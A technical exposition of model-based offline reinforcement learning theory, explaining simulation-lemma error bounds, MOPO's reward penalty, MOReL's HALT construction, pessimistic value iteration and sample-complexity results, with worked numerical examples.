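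The gap can't really get that large. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the usual argument counts some probability more than once. It lets the model misplace another 1 per cent at every step as if none had gone astray before, so over a long episode the misplaced probability adds up to more than 100 per cent. They tracked how much the two distributions over states still overlap. At least a share 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)^t remains after t steps. This leads to

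|η_M̂(π) − η_M(π)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ))

which is about 49.7 for the same numbers. No lower limit is possible without further assumptions, as Lobel and Parr prove with a pair of two-state MDPs that reach it. In one version of their example, a robot earns 1 per step while upright and nothing after a fall. In reality it falls with probability 0.01 at each step, while in the model it never falls. The predicted return is 100 and the true return is about 50.3.

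The telescoping lemma gives the same result. The policy's occupancy of the upright state is 100 in the model, and the model overestimates the value of the next state by 0.01 × 50.3, or about 0.503. The gap in return is therefore 0.99 × 100 × 0.503, or about 49.7. The simpler formula gives 99 because it counts each missed fall as a loss of 100 in future return. The true loss is only 50.3, since the robot would probably have fallen later anyway.

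With δ = 0.01, the two limits grow as follows.

| γ | Highest possible return | Simple limit on the gap | Tight limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

In the last row, even the tight limit is 91 per cent of the highest possible return. The correction makes little difference when errors are small. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.0001, it lowers the limit from 0.99 to 0.98. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result to argue that further improvement must come from training models for a different objective, not from sharper analysis of the gap.

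The error bound grows more slowly with the horizon if a task gives only one reward, at the end. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers a final reward between 0 and 1 after H steps. If the model's error is at most ε per step, the error in the predicted reward is at most Hε, plus any error in evaluating the final state. The bound is linear in H because there is only one reward to predict. For ε = 0.01, Hε is 0.1 after 10 steps and 1 after 100 steps, which is the whole range of the reward.

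All these limits use the model's worst error anywhere, so they are the same for every policy. In the two-action example, δ is 0.6 because of the unseen action, although the model predicts the return of the known action perfectly. Keeping the sum over visits gives each policy its own limit, 0 for the known action and 5.4 for the unseen one, and a penalty for model error uses this difference. The separate limits also bound how much return a learner can lose by choosing the policy with the highest return in the model. Lobel and Parr note that this policy's true return is below the best policy's by at most the sum of the two policies' gaps. In the example that sum is 0 + 5.4, and the actual loss is 2.7.

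### Learned rewards and smooth dynamics

The lemma assumes that the model has the true reward function, but many models learn the rewards too. If r̂ is the learned reward, one adds the reward error at each visit:

η_M̂(π) − η_M(π) = Σ ρ̂(s,a) [ r̂(s,a) − r(s,a) + γG(s,a) ]

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, extended the analysis of Asadi and colleagues to learned rewards. They assume that the dynamics and the policy involve no randomness and that the dynamics, the reward and the policy are all Lipschitz, with constants L_f, L_r and L_π. Let K = L_f(1 + L_π). This is the largest factor by which a small difference between two states can grow in one step, including the effect of the policy's different responses to them. If γK < 1, the gap is at most

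ε_rew/(1−γ) + ε_dyn × γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1−γ)(1−γK)]

where ε_rew is the largest error in a predicted reward and ε_dyn is the largest distance between a predicted next state and the true one.

The proof compares the real and simulated robots step by step. They start in the same state, and after one step they are at most ε_dyn apart. At each later step, the existing distance is multiplied by at most K, and the model adds a new error of at most ε_dyn. After t steps, the distance is therefore at most ε_dyn(1 + K + … + K^{t−1}). With K = 0.5, the sum in parentheses never exceeds 2, because earlier errors shrink at each step. After ten steps, the sum is 10 with K = 1 and about 113 with K = 1.5. The error in the reward at each step is at most L_r(1 + L_π) times the distance, and adding the discounted errors gives the formula.

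If K is below 1, the bound grows more slowly with the horizon than the total variation bound. For example, L_f = L_π = 0.5 and L_r = 1 give K = 0.75. When γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the factor multiplying ε_dyn then grows from about 42 to about 577, a factor of about 14. The simple total variation bound grows by a factor of 110 because it allows each error to affect the rest of the episode.

However, the condition γK < 1 is hard to meet for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, a small difference between two states can grow by at most about 1 per cent per step. A legged robot probably violates this, since a slight difference in balance can decide whether it falls. Timor and colleagues leave open the case where γK is 1 or more.

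They also compared the limit with the actual gap in 525 test cases, 375 of them from a standard family of control problems with quadratic rewards and the rest artificial. The limit held in every case, as it should if the assumptions are met. In the median case, the gap was only 1.5 per cent of the limit, but in a few cases it was more than 99 per cent. The limit is therefore a poor guide to the size of a typical gap, but one can't simply shrink it by a fixed factor.

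Timor and colleagues measured how quickly reward error and next-state error fall with more data in an artificial environment built from random neural networks. Ten times as much data cut the average squared reward error by a factor of about 9, but the average squared next-state error by a factor of only about 1.3. They suggest that the rates differ because the reward is a single number while the next state is made up of many, and they warn that the exact rates depend on the environment and the networks.

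## How does penalising model error give a lower bound on the true return?

A learner can use the telescoping lemma to guard against model error by penalising the policy, at every step in the model, by the most that the error there could add to its estimated return. If the penalties are large enough, the penalised return can't exceed the true return, however wrong the model is. MOPO (2020) applies this idea by subtracting a penalty from the reward, while MOReL (2020) ends the episode when the policy enters a region where the model's accuracy isn't guaranteed.

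### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Yu and colleagues begin with an *admissible error estimator*, a function u(s,a) that is at least as large as the distance D between the learned and true dynamics at every state and action. If D is the total variation distance, u = 1 everywhere is always admissible, because D can't be greater than 1.

The policy then trains in the model with the reward

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a), where λ = γc

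The constant c is the factor from the limit on G. It equals r_max/(1−γ) if rewards lie between 0 and r_max, and twice that if they can be as low as −r_max. If the model also learns the reward, u must cover errors in the predicted reward as well.

Let η_pen(π) be the return of a policy π under the learned dynamics and the penalised reward. This return is a lower bound on the policy's true return.

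1. Rearranging the telescoping lemma gives η_M(π) = Σ ρ̂(s,a) [r(s,a) − γG(s,a)], where ρ̂ counts the policy's visits in the model and G is the error in the expected value of the next state.
2. G is never greater than |G|, so η_M(π) ≥ Σ ρ̂(s,a) [r(s,a) − γ|G(s,a)|].
3. |G| is at most cD, which is at most cu. Hence γ|G| ≤ λu, and η_M(π) ≥ Σ ρ̂(s,a) [r(s,a) − λu(s,a)] = η_pen(π).

A learner can compute η_pen entirely in the model. The true dynamics matter only for whether u is admissible.

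In the two-action example, γ is 0.9 and c is 10, so λ is 9. The model is right about the known action, so its predicted return stays at 5.4. For the unseen action, the true distance is 0.6. With an exact estimator, the penalty lowers the predicted return from 8.1 to 8.1 − 9 × 0.6 = 2.7, and the learner now chooses the known action, which is better. If the estimator gives less than 0.3 for the unseen action, the penalty is less than 2.7, and the learner still chooses the unseen action.

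Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) used this penalty before MOPO, in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*. They subtracted γR_max/(1−γ) times an upper limit on the full summed difference between the two distributions. Since that difference is 2D, their constant is correct for rewards of both signs. They proved that the penalised return is a lower bound and used it to decide whether to replace an existing policy. Their algorithm adopts the new policy only if its penalised return is higher than the best return the existing policy could have under any dynamics within the error limits. Otherwise it keeps the existing policy, so the result is never worse than before.

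### What maximising the penalised return guarantees

A lower bound on every policy's return doesn't by itself show that the policy with the highest lower bound is any good. Yu and colleagues prove this separately. Let ε_u(π) = Σ ρ̂(s,a) u(s,a) be the total estimated error along the policy's rollouts in the model, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised return. Then for every policy π,

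η_M(π̂) ≥ η_M(π) − 2λε_u(π)

The proof has four steps.

1. η_M(π̂) ≥ η_pen(π̂), because the penalised return is a lower bound.
2. η_pen(π̂) ≥ η_pen(π), because π̂ has the highest penalised return.
3. η_pen(π) = η_M̂(π) − λε_u(π), by the definition of the penalty.
4. η_M̂(π) ≥ η_M(π) − λε_u(π), because the telescoping lemma also limits how far the model can underestimate a policy.

The factor of 2 arises because the penalty and the model's underestimate can each lower the comparison policy π's estimated return by up to λε_u(π). If the model predicts π's return exactly, the learned policy's true return is at most λε_u(π) below π's. The proof assumes that training finds the best policy in the penalised MDP. Any shortfall from the best penalised return weakens the guarantee by the same amount.

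If π is the behaviour policy, the learned policy's return is at most 2λε_u(π) lower than the behaviour policy's. Yu and colleagues expect ε_u(π) to be small in this case because the model learned from that policy's data. But λ is large for long tasks. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, λ is 99. An estimated error of 0.01 at every step then gives ε_u(π) = 1, so the bound permits a loss of 198, which is more than the maximum possible return of 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 5, the average estimated error along the behaviour policy's rollouts must be about 0.00025 or less.

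Taking π to be the optimal policy shows that the learner comes close to the best possible return if the model is accurate wherever the optimal policy goes in the model, even if it is wildly wrong elsewhere.

Most datasets lie between these cases, and the guarantee depends on the best compromise between return and error. Suppose that, again with λ = 99, a cautious policy has a true return of 40 and ε_u = 0.01, a bolder one has 70 and 0.1, and the boldest has 90 and 0.5. These policies give lower bounds of about 38, 50 and −9 on the learned policy's true return. The highest bound applies, so the learned policy's true return must be at least about 50, and nobody needs to know in advance how much risk to accept.

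The comparison policy also doesn't have to be the behaviour policy as a whole. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, consider a dataset with a few expert episodes and a large number of random ones. Imitating the whole dataset gives a poor policy, because most of the actions are random. A method that penalises uncertainty can still learn to act much like the expert, since the random episodes don't make the expert's actions more uncertain.

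### Ending the episode in unknown regions

In MOReL, Kidambi and colleagues call a state-action pair known if the total variation distance between the learned and true dynamics there is guaranteed to be at most a threshold α, and unknown otherwise. A pair without this guarantee counts as unknown even if the model happens to be accurate there.

The next step is to build a pessimistic MDP, which keeps the learned dynamics and the ordinary reward for known pairs. From an unknown pair, the policy moves to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and which gives a reward of −κ at every step. The theory assumes that rewards lie between −R_max and R_max and sets κ to R_max, so staying in HALT is at least as bad as anything that could happen in reality. A smaller κ may not be enough. If the real task gives a reward of −1 at every step and HALT gives 0, a policy can raise its return in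 the model by entering an unknown region as soon as possible.

Let η_halt(π) be the return in this MDP. Its upper limit is

η_halt(π) ≤ η_M(π) + S, where S = 2R_max D₀/(1−γ) + 2γR_max α/(1−γ)²

D₀ is the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions of starting states. The return in the pessimistic MDP can therefore exceed the true return by as much as the slack S, so it is only an approximate lower bound. MOReL has this slack because it doesn't penalise errors in the known region, while MOPO penalises every error.

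The other half of the theorem limits how pessimistic the MDP can be:

η_halt(π) ≥ η_M(π) − S − 2R_max/(1−γ) × E[γ^T]

The *hitting time* T is the number of steps the policy runs in the real environment before it first takes an unknown action. If it never takes one, T is infinite and γ^T is 0. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the last term is about 181 if the policy first takes an unknown action after 10 steps, 73 after 100 and 1.3 after 500.

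The proof uses an intermediate MDP that has HALT but follows the true dynamics in the known region.

1. Run the policy in the intermediate MDP and in reality. The two runs can stay identical until the policy takes an unknown action. After that, one run receives the worst possible reward forever, while the other receives whatever reality gives. The intermediate return is therefore never above the true return, and it is below it by at most the hitting-time term.
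2. Now replace the true dynamics in the known region with the learned ones. By the same overlap argument as in Lobel and Parr's limit, the two simulations have separated after t steps with probability at most 1 − (1 − α)^t. Once separated, their rewards can differ by at most 2R_max per step. Adding these differences gives the α term in S, and the same argument for the starting states gives the D₀ term.

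The slack can be very large. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and α = 0.01, the α term is 198, although returns can only range from −100 to 100. With α = 0.0001, the term is about 2. An intermediate step in the proof has a better expression, which is twice the tight limit that Lobel and Parr later derived for rewards between 0 and 1. Keeping it would reduce the 198 to about 99.5.

S is the same for every policy, so subtracting it gives a strict lower bound without changing which policy is best. The slack still weakens the guarantee for the learned policy. Applying the upper limit to that policy and the lower limit to the optimal one shows that the learned policy falls short of the optimum by at most

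2S + 2R_max/(1−γ) × E[γ^T] + any shortfall in planning

where T is the optimal policy's hitting time. Kidambi and colleagues also compare the learned policy with the behaviour policy, for environments with finitely many states and actions. With enough data, every pair that the behaviour policy visits becomes known, so its hitting time is infinite. Apart from any shortfall in planning, the learned policy is then worse by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

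In the two-action example, the unseen action leads to HALT as long as α is below that action's true distance of 0.6 and the detector satisfies the definition. Real rewards in this example are never negative, so HALT can give a reward of 0 and still be pessimistic. The unseen action then has a return of 0, which is lower than the known action's 5.4. With κ = 1, the unseen action would have a return of −9.

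Kidambi and colleagues also tracked the pessimistic return and the true return during training on their four simulated robots. The two rose together, and the pessimistic return never went far above the true one. They called a pair unknown when an ensemble's disagreement exceeded a threshold. This rule doesn't guarantee any value of α, so the result doesn't test the theorem, but it does show that an approximate lower bound is possible in practice.

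### The loss that no offline method can avoid

The hitting-time term reflects a limit on what anyone can learn from a fixed dataset. Suppose the unseen action in the example leads to Good with probability 0.9 in one possible world and 0.3 in another. The dataset is the same in both worlds because it doesn't contain that action. Choosing the known action loses 2.7 in the first world, and choosing the unseen action loses 2.7 in the second. Choosing at random loses 1.35 on average in each, and no method can guarantee a smaller average loss in both.

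Kidambi and colleagues build a harder case to show how this loss grows with the horizon. The environment is a chain of states, and only the last state gives a reward. In each state, one of three actions leads forward, but for almost every state the dataset doesn't show which one. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always takes the right action crosses the chain in about 46 steps. A policy that guesses needs at least 10,000 steps on average, and by then discounting has reduced the reward to almost nothing. Most episodes begin in the last state, so the optimal policy rarely needs the unseen actions.

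Let ε be the share of the optimal policy's discounted visits that go to pairs missing from the dataset. For discount factors close to 1 and small ε, any offline method can lose at least a constant times

R_max ε / [(1−γ)² log(1/(1−γ))]

With unlimited data, MOReL's loss is at most 2R_max ε/(1−γ)² plus any loss from imperfect planning. This upper limit grows in the same way as the lower limit, except for the logarithm. Kidambi and colleagues give ¼ as the constant in the lower limit, but their chain allows up to about ten times as many unseen visits as they state, so it supports a constant nearer to 1/40. The smaller constant doesn't change how the loss depends on ε and the horizon.

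The upper limit in terms of ε can also be much weaker than the hitting-time limit. Suppose the optimal policy enters an unknown region after 500 steps and stays there. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the hitting-time term is 1.3, but the version based on visits gives 131 because it includes every later step in the region. MOReL's unknown region can also be smaller than the set of state-action pairs missing from the data, if the model is accurate on similar states that the data doesn't cover.

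The choice of dataset made a large difference in the experiments too. Kidambi and colleagues also trained MOReL on a dataset in which data from an untrained policy replaced the same amount of data from the partly trained policy.

| Robot | Return with data from an untrained policy | Return with data from a partly trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| hopper | 2,354 | 3,642 |
| half-cheetah | 2,698 | 6,028 |
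| walker2d | 1,290 | 3,709 |
| ant | 1,001 | 3,663 |

This fits the theory, since a good policy is likely to leave the untrained policy's data sooner. But the experiment didn't measure hitting times, and the two datasets differ in other ways.

### Soft penalties and hard cuts

Yu and colleagues argue that a soft penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 at every step, γ is 0.99, and at step 50 it must make one uncertain move with u = 0.1. MOPO's penalty with λ = 99 reduces the return from 100 to about 94. A hard cut with α below 0.1 reduces it to about 40, even if HALT gives a reward of 0, because the robot loses all later rewards.

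The comparison reverses when a policy spends a long time in a slightly uncertain region. With λ = 99, the penalty exceeds the largest possible reward when u is above about 0.0101. A robot that receives a reward of 1 per step with u = 0.02 everywhere has a penalised return of −98, which is worse than the 0 it would get by going straight to a HALT state. A hard cut with α = 0.02 leaves the predicted return at 100 and accounts for the possible error in the slack.

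The two methods also respond differently to a bad estimate. In the table below, the correct choice is always the known action, whose true distance is 0. The unseen action's true distance is 0.6. The hard cut treats a pair as unknown if its estimated distance is above 0.1, and HALT gives a reward of 0.

| Estimate for known action | Estimate for unseen action | Soft penalty: known / unseen | Hard cut: known / unseen |
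|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 5.4 / 2.7 | 5.4 / 0 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 5.4 / 6.3 | 5.4 / 0 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 5.4 / 7.65 | 5.4 / 8.1 |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 4.05 / 2.7 | 0 / 0 |

In the second row, the error estimate for the unseen action is a third of the true error. This makes the soft penalty too small, but the hard cut still works because the estimate is above the threshold. Both methods fail in the third row, where the estimator misses nearly all of the error. In the last row, a false alarm about the known action has little effect on the soft method, but the hard cut leaves the learner with no reason to prefer either action.

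*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. Its method, MC-ETM, learns an *energy*, a number that is low for plausible next states and high for implausible ones. If even the most plausible next state has an energy above a threshold, the state-action pair is outside the trusted region in the theory, and the method ends the rollout. Inside the region, the method subtracts a penalty based on how much the ensemble members' predictions differ in value.

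The reason for combining them is that disagreement within an ensemble may be a reasonable measure of error near the data but meaningless far away. The theory therefore assumes only that β times the disagreement u covers the error inside the trusted region. For rewards of at most R_max in size, Fang and colleagues limit the learned policy's shortfall to

2β × (the optimal policy's discounted total of u inside the region) + 2R_max/(1−γ) × (the probability that it ever leaves the region)

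Unlike MOReL's hitting-time term, the second part doesn't depend on when the policy leaves. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and an unlimited horizon, if a policy is certain to leave after 500 steps, the penalty is 200 in this formula and 1.3 in MOReL's.

The proof subtracts R_max/(1−γ) when the policy leaves the trusted region, but the algorithm ends the rollout, so the policy earns 0 from then on. A return of 0 is pessimistic only if future returns can't be negative. On half-cheetah, where a random policy earns about −280, ending a rollout can give a higher return than continuing it.

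Fang and colleagues tested both parts on the medium datasets of D4RL and found that both helped, the penalty much more than the cut. On hopper, the full method scored 107.0, compared with 93.5 without the cut and 69.3 without the penalty. Removing the cut lowered the score by about 3 points on each of walker2d and half-cheetah, while removing the penalty lowered it by 27 and 22 points, respectively. The researchers chose the penalty weight and the energy threshold separately for each dataset, so the results don't show how well the combination works with settings chosen in advance.

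### Valid bounds, tight bounds and good policies

It's easy to run together three claims about a pessimistic return: that it is a valid lower bound, that it is close to the true return, and that maximising it gives a good policy. Buckman and colleagues prove a result that separates them. Let f(π) be any score that a learner maximises, let π̂ be the policy with the highest score, and let π* be the optimal policy. For any policy π, the learner's loss satisfies

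η_M(π*) − η_M(π̂) ≤ [η_M(π*) − η_M(π)] + [η_M(π) − f(π)] + max over all policies π′ of [f(π′) − η_M(π′)]

The first bracket is how far π is from optimal, the second is how much the score underestimates π's return, and the last term is the largest overestimate of any policy's return. The bound holds because the loss equals the sum of the first two brackets, f(π) − f(π̂), and f(π̂) − η_M(π̂). The difference f(π) − f(π̂) can't be positive because π̂ has the highest score, and f(π̂) − η_M(π̂) can't exceed the largest overestimate.

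If the score is a valid lower bound, the last term is at most 0. The learner then needs only one good policy that the score doesn't underestimate much, and the bound can be very loose for the other policies. Without pessimism, the score also couldn't greatly overestimate any policy, which is much harder to achieve with limited data.

A valid lower bound can still lead the learner to choose the worse action. With u = 1 everywhere, the penalty in the two-action example lowers every policy's return by 90. The known action's return becomes −84.6 and the unseen action's −81.9, so the learner still picks the unseen action. A more realistic failure occurs if u is 0.5 for the known action, 0.6 for the unseen one and 0 elsewhere. This estimator is admissible, and the bound is exact for the unseen action, but the penalised returns are 0.9 for the known action and 2.7 for the unseen one. The learner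 chooses the unseen action, although it is worse, because the bound is loose for the known action.

An invalid bound can also lead to the right choice. If u is 0.4 for the unseen action and 0 for the known one, the unseen action's penalised return is 4.5, which is well above its true return of 2.7 but still below the known action's penalised return.

Buckman and colleagues also study learners that apply only a fraction of the full penalty. In their guarantee, a larger fraction increases the loss of return from uncertainty about one good policy and reduces the loss from uncertainty about the most uncertain policy. The second uncertainty is always at least as large as the first, so the full penalty gives the best guarantee. They nevertheless write that the best fraction generally lies between zero and one. The two claims are compatible because the guarantee describes the worst case, and most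 environments are not that bad.

The penalties in the theory are often far too large. One reviewer of the paper by Yu and colleagues called its bound "very loose in general", because it allows for every possible value function. Petrik and colleagues make a similar point about their own penalty, which is set as if any misplaced probability could make the difference between the best and worst imaginable futures, even if neither is reachable. They prove that the penalised return never exceeds the policy's worst return under any dynamics within the error limits, and it can be far lower.

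They also describe a case in which a valid bound blocks an obvious improvement. A new policy earns 1 more than the existing one, whatever the true dynamics are, but both pass through the same uncertain state. Depending on what happens there, the existing policy earns between −10 and 10 and the new one between −9 and 11. The safety test compares the new policy's worst case, −9, with the existing policy's best case, 10, and rejects the new policy. The penalised return would be at most −9, so it would fail the test too.

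*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) reports that, in a small grid environment, the penalty that worked was more than 30,000 times smaller than the theory required. The theoretical penalty was about 100/√N, where N is the number of times the dataset contains the state-action pair, but the coefficient that worked was about 0.003. At 0.004 or more, the policy avoided the goal, and at 0.002 or less, the penalty had almost no effect. The proof doesn't apply to a penalty as small as the one that worked. That penalty still gave good policies on this task, though not reliably on very small datasets.

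More accurate penalties don't always give better policies either. Yu and colleagues replaced MOPO's error estimate with the model's actual prediction error, which they computed with the simulator. This is the distance between the predicted and true next states, so it still isn't total variation distance. The average return rose from 6,406 to 6,984 on the mixed half-cheetah data but fell from 4,017 to 3,819 on the jumping task.

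A good policy is therefore weak evidence that the bound is tight or even valid. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained several offline methods on datasets whose rewards they had replaced with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. On hopper, the resulting policies often did much better than the behaviour policy, and some beat policies trained with the true rewards. The pessimistic return can't have been a meaningful bound on the true return, because it was based on the wrong rewards.

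Li and colleagues explain that a pessimistic method favours policies that stay within the dataset for a long time. Many datasets contain long recordings of success and short recordings of failure, since an episode ends when the robot falls. A policy that stays within such data for a long time therefore keeps the robot upright, whatever the rewards are. The experiments used methods without a dynamics model, but Li and colleagues also prove that MOPO and MOReL have the same tendency if pessimistic enough. They recommend training each method with wrong rewards as well as the true ones, to measure how much of its score comes from maximising the return.

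## When can the model's error be bounded from data alone?

A penalty gives a guaranteed lower bound only if it covers the model's true error. The learner can't compute that error because it doesn't know the true dynamics. It can only look for an upper bound on the error, as *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) points out. Ordinary statistics provides one for problems with few states and actions. For a robot whose state is a list of continuous numbers, every useful bound depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm.

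### Counting visits

Suppose the dataset contains n samples of one action in one state, and there are S possible next states. The simplest model uses the observed frequencies. If 300 of 1,000 samples led to some state, the model gives that state a probability of 0.3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total variation distance D between the frequencies and the true probabilities satisfies

D ≤ √( ln((2^S − 2)/δ) / (2n) )

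Weissman and colleagues proved this bound in 2003. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) restates and refines it, and *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) gives a short proof.

1. D is the model's largest error in the probability of any event, and here an event is a set of next states. There are 2^S such sets. The model can't be wrong about the empty set or the set of all states, which leaves 2^S − 2.
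2. For any one set, the observed frequency is an average of n yes-or-no outcomes. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, it exceeds the true probability by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²).
3. The probability that this happens for at least one set is at most (2^S − 2)e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound.

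With 10 states there are 1,022 sets to consider. The table shows the bound at 95 per cent confidence and MOPO's penalty, which is 99 times the bound when γ = 0.99 and rewards are between 0 and 1.

| Samples of the action | Limit on D | Penalty per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 0.070 | 7.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.022 | 2.2 |
| 49,000 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0022 | 0.22 |

After 1,000 samples, the penalty is still seven times the maximum one-step reward of 1. Quadrupling the number of samples only halves the penalty. The penalty is large mostly because of the factor of 99, not because the statistical bound is loose. If the ten next states are equally likely, the actual distance after 1,000 samples is about 0.038 on average, so the bound is less than twice the typical error. Using the actual distance instead of the bound would still give a penalty of about 3.7.

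The guarantee has to hold for every state and action at once, but this raises the limit on the model's error only a little. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) divides the permitted failure probability among all the state-action pairs. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 pairs, and dividing 5 per cent by 40 raises the limit after 1,000 samples from 0.070 to 0.083. An action with no samples could have any outcome, so its limit is 1 and its penalty is 99.

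The number of states matters much more, because ln(2^S) is proportional to S. Dividing each of the half-cheetah's 17 state numbers into ten intervals gives 10¹⁷ cells. It then takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ samples of the same action in the same cell to bring the bound below 1, where it starts to be informative. D4RL's largest half-cheetah dataset has 2 million transitions in total. Mardia and colleagues derive tighter limits for cases with many outcomes, but no inequality of this kind can make up for the missing data. If all the cells were equally likely, 2 million samples would miss nearly all of them, and the observed frequencies would in fact be almost entirely wrong.

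### Penalties based on variance

A bound based on total variation distance covers every possible value function, but the learner needs a bound for only one, V. If V is fixed in advance and lies between 0 and 100, applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to V(s′) gives a penalty of about 4.3 after 1,000 samples, and this penalty doesn't depend on the number of states.

Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance of V(s′). If its standard deviation is σ, the error G in the expected value satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

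|G| ≤ σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 100 ln(2/δ)/(3n)

When all the likely next states are about equally good, σ is small. With σ = 5, the penalty after 1,000 samples is about 0.55, less than the highest possible reward. With σ = 50, the largest possible standard deviation, the penalty is about 4.4, no smaller than one that ignores the variance. σ is also unknown, so practical versions estimate the variance from the observed frequencies and enlarge the second term.

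These calculations assume that V doesn't depend on the samples, but the learner computes V from the same data, and training favours values that the errors have inflated. Earlier algorithms avoided this by using fresh samples for every update of V, which left few samples for each. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner can reuse all its samples if it subtracts a Bernstein penalty. Their proof compares V with a nearly equal version that is computed without the samples from one state and is therefore independent of them.

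The number of samples that their method needs to come within ε of the optimal return is, apart from constants and logarithms,

S C / ((1−γ)³ ε²)

C measures how well the dataset covers the optimal policy. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of a pair's share of the policy's discounted visits to its share of the dataset. If the policy spends 20 per cent of its visits on a pair that makes up 1 per cent of the data, C is at least 20. Earlier guarantees for similar methods had (1−γ)⁵ in place of (1−γ)³. Reusing samples removes one of the two extra factors of 1−γ and the Bernstein penalty removes the other, so with γ = 0.99 each saves a factor of 100. Li, Shi and colleagues also prove that no method can do better in the worst case, except by logarithmic factors.

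This can be far fewer samples than there are transition probabilities to estimate. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the table has 10 million entries, and most of them can be badly wrong while the policy is still close to optimal. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) shows how much more data is needed when the model has to meet a stricter requirement. In its setting, the learner explores first and finds out the rewards afterwards. The number of episodes needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the number of states, S, if the rewards come from a small class known in advance, but with S² if they can be anything. The paper proves that the S² growth is unavoidable. A model that has to be right for every possible reward must get the whole distribution right, which a bound on total variation distance also requires.

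The constants in these theorems are very large. For 10 states, γ = 0.99, C = 1 and a permitted loss of 5, the condition in Li, Shi and colleagues requires about 50 trillion samples. With the constants they prove, the penalty for an action with 1,000 samples is at its cap of 100. They call the constants conservative. The result shows how the need for data grows with the horizon and the number of states, but it can't be used to estimate how much data a given problem needs.

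### Pessimistic value iteration

Counting treats each state-action pair separately, so it gives no information about an untried action. A learner can do better if it knows that different actions have something in common. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) study this case for tasks that last H steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step.

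1. For each state and action, estimate the reward plus the expected value of the next state, using the pessimistic values already computed for the following step.
2. Subtract Γ(s,a), a limit on the error of that estimate. With high probability, the limits must hold for all states, actions and steps at once.
3. Restrict the result to the range of possible returns.
4. Choose the action with the highest result, which becomes the pessimistic value of the state.

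If the limits hold, the learned policy's return is below the optimal policy's by at most twice the sum of Γ(s,a) along the optimal policy's path in the true environment. Large values of Γ elsewhere don't affect this guarantee. MOPO's guarantee has the same form, but the sum is taken along the policy's path in the learned model.

To compute Γ, they assume a *linear MDP*. Each state-action pair has a known list of d numbers, its *features* φ(s,a), and the expected reward and all transition probabilities are linear functions of these. The first step of the algorithm is then a linear regression, and the limit is

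Γ(s,a) = β √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ )

The matrix Λ is the identity plus the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded pairs at that step, so it measures how much data there is in each direction of the feature space. The factor β is a constant times dH times the square root of a logarithm.

Suppose there are two features, and the dataset has 900 samples of an action with features (1, 0) and 100 of another with features (0, 1). The square root is about 0.033 for the first action and 0.10 for the second. A third action, with features (½, ½), behaves like an even mixture of the two. Its square root is only 0.052, even though the dataset has no samples of it. If all 1,000 samples had been of the first action, the third action's square root would be 0.50. When every state-action pair has its own feature, the square root is 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of samples of that pair, so the method reduces to counting samples.

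Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this guarantee in the worst case by more than the factor β and a constant. They assume nothing about how the data were collected, except that the transitions come from the environment itself. However, the features must be given, and nobody has a list of features in which a walking robot's dynamics are known to be linear. The guarantee doesn't cover a neural network that learns its own features from the data.

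### Optimising against every consistent model

In *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, Uehara and Sun (2021) keep every candidate model that fits the data almost as well as the best one, instead of bounding the error for each state and action. In one version, they keep a model if its average log-likelihood on the dataset is within a small margin of the highest. The learner then chooses the policy whose lowest return across the remaining models is highest.

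If the true dynamics are among the remaining models, a policy's rating is a lower bound on its true return. Petrik and colleagues showed that the penalised return never exceeds the worst return under any dynamics within the error limits, so computing that worst case directly gives a bound at least as tight as the penalised return, and possibly much tighter.

In the two-action example, suppose the dataset has 1,000 samples of the known action and the frequencies match the true probabilities. Models that give the known action a probability of Good between about 0.56 and 0.64 are consistent with the data, so the known action's lowest return is about 5.0. The data don't constrain the unseen action, so its lowest return is 0. If an engineer knows that the unseen action is at least half as likely to reach Good as the known one, removing all models that violate this raises the unseen action's lowest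 return to about 2.5, close to its true return of 2.7. But if the engineer wrongly believes that the unseen action is always better, every remaining model predicts a higher return for it, and the learner picks the worse action.

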